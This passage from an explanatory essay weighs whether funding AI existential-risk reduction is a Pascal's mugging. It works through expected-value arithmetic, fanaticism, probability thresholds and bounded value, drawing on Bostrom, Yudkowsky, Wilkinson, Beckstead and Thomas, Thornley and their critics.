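These limits apply to the risk *if* people build ASI, while the table uses the risk over the whole decade. With a 1% chance of ASI and a 10% chance of extinction if it comes, the decade's risk is only 0.1%, far too low to justify a halt now. If ASI were clearly about to arrive, the risk would be close to 10%, and a halt would be worth it on the table's assumptions. Someone with those estimates should put off the decision to halt, but should fund research now, including ways to tell when ASI is near and to stop its development in time. Someone who accepts the AI Futures Project's 35–65% chance of ASI and the same 10% can't put off the decision for this reason, because her estimate of the decade's risk is already at least 3.5–6.5%.

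## When the probability is extremely small

In the last section's examples, the smallest risk that justified any spending was 0.009%. Another argument for working on AI risk applies even when the probability is minute, because it multiplies that probability by an enormous stake. Many people distrust such arguments, and some of them think the whole case for AI safety is an argument of this kind.

The best-known example is Pascal's wager. The 17th-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that someone unsure whether God exists should live as a believer, because the sacrifice is finite and the reward, if God exists, is infinite. Any probability above zero multiplied by infinity is infinite, so the argument works as well at one in a million as at one half. A standard reply is that there are many possible gods, including one who admits only atheists to heaven. Every way of living then has an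 infinite expected reward, so the wager gives no reason to choose one over another.

### Pascal's mugging

The problem arises even when the stakes are finite, as Yudkowsky argued in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). A stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if you refuse, to use magic powers from outside our universe to kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. In this notation, 3↑3 is 27, and 3↑↑3 is 3²⁷, or about 7.6 trillion. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents about 7.6 trillion 3s high, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is vastly larger still. Even if you think the probability that he is telling the truth has as many zeros after the decimal point as the Bible has letters, multiplying 3↑↑↑↑3 by that probability hardly changes it.

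Larger threats should be harder to believe, but the stakes can grow much faster than the probability shrinks. One common prior gives a claim a lower probability the longer its shortest description is. For example, a listener might give a stranger's threat against 9 people a probability of one in 10¹⁵, and divide that by 100 for every extra symbol needed to write the number of people threatened.

| People threatened | Size of the number | Chance that the threat is real | Expected deaths |
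| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 | 9 | 1 in 10¹⁵ | 9 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 9↑9 | 387 million | 1 in 10¹⁹ | 4 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 9↑(9↑9) | It has 369,693,100 digits | 1 in 10²³ | A number with 369,693,077 digits |

(The brackets only show the order of the steps, so they don't count as symbols.)

The reply about many gods is less effective here. Another stranger might kill just as many people if you *do* pay, but the two chances cancel only if they are exactly equal. If they differ at all, the difference multiplied by 3↑↑↑↑3 outweighs everything else. Yudkowsky had no solution, but said he would sooner doubt his grasp of rationality than hand over the five dollars.

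Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turned the problem into a dialogue. The mugger first promises to bring back double the money in Pascal's wallet, then ten times as much, then 2,000 times. Pascal puts the chance of getting ten times the money at one in 1,000, and the chance of getting 2,000 times much lower, since he doubts that the man has so much money. The mugger then claims magic powers and asks how likely he is to keep any promise, however extravagant. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶). After hearing this number, the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) extra happy days for the wallet, which is worth one happy day. The expected gain is 10¹⁸/10¹⁶ − 1 = 99 happy days, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

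### Bostrom's calculation

People who compare AI safety to this story often have in mind a calculation by Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, published in 2013. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, each living about 100 years, the future holds

10⁹ × 10⁹ / 100 = 10¹⁶ lives

Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, is then worth 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 100 million lives.

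If future minds run on computers and spread through space, Bostrom's estimate rises to 10⁵² lives. He writes that even if this has only a 1% chance of being right, cutting the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives, or 10²⁰. (His inputs actually give 10⁵² × 10⁻² × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰. The stake is so large that an error of a factor of ten billion makes no difference to the conclusion.)

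When enough lives are at stake, almost anything can seem urgent. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a mugger in a pub asks for a free pint and appeals to the long-term future instead of magic. If there is one chance in 10³⁰ that buying the pint leads to humanity's survival, and 10⁵² lives depend on that survival, then buying it saves 10²² lives in expectation.

Thorstad's *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* argues that estimates of the stake are too high, starting with how they treat cumulative risk. Surviving one danger secures the whole future only if nothing else destroys it. If every later century carries a 1% risk of extinction, humanity can expect to last about 100 more centuries, not ten million. The stake then falls from 10¹⁶ lives to 10¹¹, and Bostrom's figure of 100 million lives falls to 1,000. The 10¹⁶ estimate holds only if the risk soon drops to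 around one in ten million per century and stays there.

Bostrom's paper describes estimates of 10–20% for this century as typical among people who have studied the question, so its argument doesn't depend on the total risk being tiny. It uses tiny numbers to show how little a precaution would have to reduce the risk to be worthwhile.

### Fanaticism and the devil's offers

Philosophers call the willingness to accept such bargains fanaticism. Wilkinson (2022), in *In defense of fanaticism*, defines it as the view that for any probability *ε* above zero and any finite good *v*, there is a finite good *V* so large that a chance *ε* of *V*, and otherwise nothing, is better than *v* for certain. Anyone who maximises expected value and puts no upper limit on value has to agree, since any *V* above *v*/*ε* is large enough.

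Most people find it absurd to give up a sure good for a tiny chance of an enormous one, but this choice is surprisingly hard to avoid. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying woman with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 99.9%. She accepts, and he keeps offering new tickets, each multiplying the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. If she keeps accepting, she eventually has almost no chance of getting any extra years.

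| Swaps | Years of happy life | Chance of getting them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 90% |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 37% |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ | 0.005% |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ | Less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Each swap looks like a bargain. After 50,000 of them she has exchanged a certain year for almost certain death that night. Beckstead and Thomas show that any theory of how to value such prospects must have at least one of three faults:

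- Recklessness, which is nearly the same as fanaticism: the last ticket, or one like it, is better than the first.
- Timidity: at some swap, even an unlimited increase in the prize can't make up for a tiny drop in its probability.
- Non-transitivity: each ticket is better than the one before, but the last isn't better than the first.

If a theory isn't timid, then for every ticket there is a better one with a slightly lower chance of winning, and enough swaps bring that chance as low as you like. If "better than" is also transitive, meaning that it carries over from one swap to the next, the last ticket is better than the first, and the theory is reckless. Few philosophers want to give up transitivity, because someone who prefers B to A, C to B and A to C might pay for each swap and end up with the option they started with. So the choice is mostly between recklessness and timidity.

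### Wilkinson's case for accepting fanaticism

Wilkinson starts with a similar chain of swaps but grants that an opponent could refuse one of them. His other arguments are about what else the opponent would then have to accept.

Suppose a donor won't give up saving 1,000 lives for certain in return for a one-in-a-billion chance of saving any number of people, however large. If she would give up saving one life for such a chance, then multiplying the number of lives on both sides by 1,000 reverses her choice, although she thinks each life counts equally. If she wouldn't give up even the smallest certain benefit, then somewhere between one in a billion and certainty there must be two almost identical probabilities for which she thinks no benefit at the lower one, not even saving a trillion people, is better than a trivial benefit at the higher one.

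In the strangest argument, the same donor cares about the total amount of good in history, including the past, but doesn't know how well life went in the ancient Indus Valley. She can save one life for certain or take a one-in-a-billion chance of saving a vast number. For any total the world might reach, saving one life makes the difference only if the world would otherwise fall short by less than one life. The gamble has a one-in-a-billion chance of making the difference however large the shortfall, as long as it could save enough lives. If her uncertainty about the past is wide enough, on the order of a billion lives, and has the right shape, the gamble gives a better chance of reaching *every* total, so she can hardly refuse it. But she knows that if archaeologists told her exactly how well life went in the Indus Valley, she would refuse the gamble whatever the answer was. Wilkinson considers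 this more absurd than fanaticism.

Real uncertainty about one ancient civilisation may not be that wide, as Wilkinson accepts for Egypt. But he cites work by Christian Tarsney suggesting that uncertainty about how many planets have life is wide enough for gambles with a one-in-a-billion chance. Separately, Tarsney (2023) finds in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* that people who reject fanaticism in every case must give up at least one of three very plausible principles, one of which forbids circular preferences.

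Accepting fanaticism also has serious drawbacks. As Beckstead and Thomas point out, a reckless theory ranks any chance of an infinite good, however tiny, above every finite good. One of Wilkinson's examples is research on computers made of positronium, an exotic form of matter that might allow minds to run forever. Even if this research had only one chance in 10¹⁰⁰ of success, a fanatic should fund it instead of saving a billion people from malaria. She would also have to choose between AI safety and positronium research based on which has the larger chance of producing an infinite good, and nobody knows how to compare those chances.

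### Ignoring small probabilities

Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in 1714 that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, and the philosophers Nick Smith and Bradley Monton have defended versions of this rule. Monton argues that we live only once, and that maximising expected value works well over a long series of gambles, but nobody lives long enough to win at odds of one in a quadrillion. Wilkinson replies that the good of the whole world depends on countless people's choices, so long shots can succeed across all those choices taken together. This reply works for odds of one in a million, but at one in 10¹⁰⁰, even a hundred billion people taking a billion gambles each would almost certainly win nothing.

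The main difficulty is that a threshold can give opposite answers for the same danger, depending on how people divide it up. Imagine a government that ignores every risk below one in a million and faces 10,000 separate threats to human survival, each with a one-in-ten-million chance of happening this year. It ignores them all, although together they come to

10,000 × 1/10,000,000 = 0.1%

If an official filed the same threats under a single heading, the total would be a thousand times the threshold.

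Gregory Lewis, in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, estimates that crossing a British road without looking carries a risk of serious injury of about 8 in a million. Someone who ignored risks below one in 100,000 would never look. Over 80 years of crossing once a day, that person would have about a 20% chance of serious injury.

Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by having people rank all possible outcomes together and set aside only the extreme best and worst ends, except to break ties. A government that considered its 10,000 threats together would then take them seriously. But Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise version of the rule, including this one, leads either to fanatical choices or to circular preferences. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, adds that someone who ignores a possibility doesn't care whether its probability rises a thousandfold while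 staying below the threshold, or whether it would kill one person or a billion.

### Limits on value and on belief

Another way to resist the mugger is to put a ceiling on how good any outcome can be. If no outcome can be worth more than 800 billion lives, a hundred times the present population, then an offer from a stranger with one chance in 10¹⁶ of keeping his word is worth at most 0.00008 lives on average. Under the same ceiling, Bostrom's cut in existential risk of a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at most 8,000 lives instead of 100 million.

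But then the value of helping people depends on how close the world already is to the ceiling. If distant galaxies were full of happy lives, lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty would be worth almost nothing, which Beckstead and Thomas consider implausible. They are even more doubtful about a limit on how bad things can get, because another year of suffering doesn't seem to matter less when there has already been a lot of it.

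The third response is to assign lower probabilities to larger promises. The economist Robin Hanson proposed a "leverage penalty", according to Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging*. In the version in EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging*, a claim to affect 10ⁿ people gets a prior probability of 1 in 10ⁿ, so the expected number of people affected is one, whatever number the mugger names. The rule makes some sense because hardly anyone can be the one person on whom a huge number of others depend.

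Yudkowsky objected that the penalty could also apply to claims that are probable enough to act on. For example, an astronomer with the only rocket able to deflect an approaching asteroid could save 10¹⁶ future people. To reach even odds that she is in this position, she would need evidence 10¹⁶ times likelier if she is than if she isn't. She might reasonably trust her telescope on weaker evidence than that. Yudkowsky also considered a penalty on any hypothesis that requires a very large universe, but this penalty would favour the idea that galaxies are small lights on a painted backdrop.

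Someone can refuse the mugger without knowing which of these solutions is right. Which one she accepts matters only if she faces a real decision with the same structure.

### Whether AI safety has the same structure

Most published estimates put the total risk from AI at a fraction of a percent or higher, which is not minute. Even the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a median of 0.38%. Supporters of AI safety often treat this as a full answer to the charge that they are falling for Pascal's mugging.

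It is only a partial answer, as Thornley (2026) explains in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, because the probability that counts is the probability that *your action* makes the difference. Imagine that God will toss a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if tails. A stranger offers to make it land heads in return for your wallet. The risk of hell is 50%, but you should still keep your wallet, because paying almost certainly won't affect the coin.

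For one donor this probability can be very small. The $10 billion research programme in the last section lowered the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 0.099%, a reduction of one in 100,000. The proportional share of that reduction for a donor who gives $1,000 of the money is one in a trillion.

Thornley thinks many people's chances are much better than such numbers suggest, because they are at most about four acquaintances away from presidents and the heads of AI companies. But millions of other people are just as close, so this shows that a person can have influence, but not how much. In the discussion of his essay, he also agreed that governments are in a different position, since it is fairly uncontroversial that they could lower a high risk.

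In a country of 50 million people, one vote might have a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding an election. If the better party would make each citizen $200 better off, the total benefit is $10 billion, and the vote is worth $1,000 to the country on average. In a country ten times the size, the chance would be about a tenth as large and the benefit ten times as large, so the vote would be worth about the same. It would be strange to call voting there a Pascal's mugging just because the chance is smaller.

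Vaccination has the same structure. Suppose a vaccine lowers each child's risk of dying from a disease by one in 2 million. It will almost certainly make no difference to any one child, but if 20 million children receive it, it will save about ten lives. A health ministry that ignored chances this small would not offer the vaccine, and those children would die.

Both examples support looking at what a group achieves together. If 10,000 researchers together would cut a 4% risk by a tenth, each one's average share of the reduction is 0.4 percentage points / 10,000, or one in 2.5 million. If they all ignored a chance that small, the whole reduction would be lost. Lewis adds that pilots train for engine failures they will probably never see, and nobody thinks they have been tricked into doing so. He suggests that no one should worry about Pascal's mugging when the probability is at least one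 in a million.

The comparison with AI is weaker in one respect, because nobody has a record of averted AI catastrophes. Health officials can count deaths among vaccinated and unvaccinated children, and political scientists can study close elections. In a comment on Lewis's essay, Chappell proposed that the evidence behind a probability matters more than its size. On this view, a one-in-a-trillion chance based on good asteroid data should be taken at face value, but a number that someone has more or less made up could be wrong by many orders of magnitude. Lewis's answer is to lower a poorly supported estimate, perhaps by a lot, and then act on the lower figure as usual.

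### If the estimates are too high

Critics can accept all this and still reply that the total risk only looks large because the people estimating it have exaggerated, and that the true probability is small enough to make the case Pascalian after all. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that giving a high figure has become a way to show loyalty to the AI safety community. They also think that scoring rules push uncertain forecasters towards the high end of their range, because the rules impose an enormous penalty for giving almost no chance to something that then happens.

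The scoring rule doesn't distort the estimate of a forecaster who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million. She gets the best expected score by stating the average, about 0.5%, which is her credence. But social pressure could easily raise everyone's figures together, and averaging their answers would not remove that bias.

The size of the exaggeration matters. If the real risk were 0.01% rather than 0.1%, the $10 billion programme would save 8,000 expected lives among people now alive instead of 80,000, which is worse value for money but still within the ordinary range. If the real risk were one in a billion, it would save 0.08 lives. Its supporters would then have to appeal to the 10¹⁶ or 10⁵² lives of the far future, and their argument would have the same form as the mugger's.

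Showing that the estimates are unreliable doesn't establish a risk that low. Suppose a reader thinks the critics are probably right and the risk is one in a billion, but would put it at 1% if they are wrong. For her overall estimate to fall below one in a million, she has to think there is less than a one-in-10,000 chance that the critics are wrong. She would need a positive reason to think catastrophe nearly impossible, such as strong evidence that people could always regain control of a system that misbehaved. Evidence about the effect of safety work is easier to get. If researchers repeatedly found that a training method reduced dangerous behaviour in new and more capable systems, a donor could estimate her share from measurements instead of guessing. If such methods kept failing as systems improved, her share would shrink even if the total risk were high.

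A donor also has to compare AI research with other uses of her money. At $5,000 per life, $1,000 given to a malaria charity saves 0.2 lives on average. Her share of the AI research programme lowers the risk of extinction by one in a trillion, which saves an average of 0.008 lives among people now alive, so the malaria donation saves 25 times as many. For the research to do more good, humanity's survival would have to be worth at least 200 billion lives. If every later century carries a 1% risk of extinction, only about 100 billion people can be expected to live in the future. If humanity has Bostrom's billion safe years, the number is 50,000 times the 200 billion needed. Her choice therefore depends mostly on how long she expects humanity to last if it survives AI.
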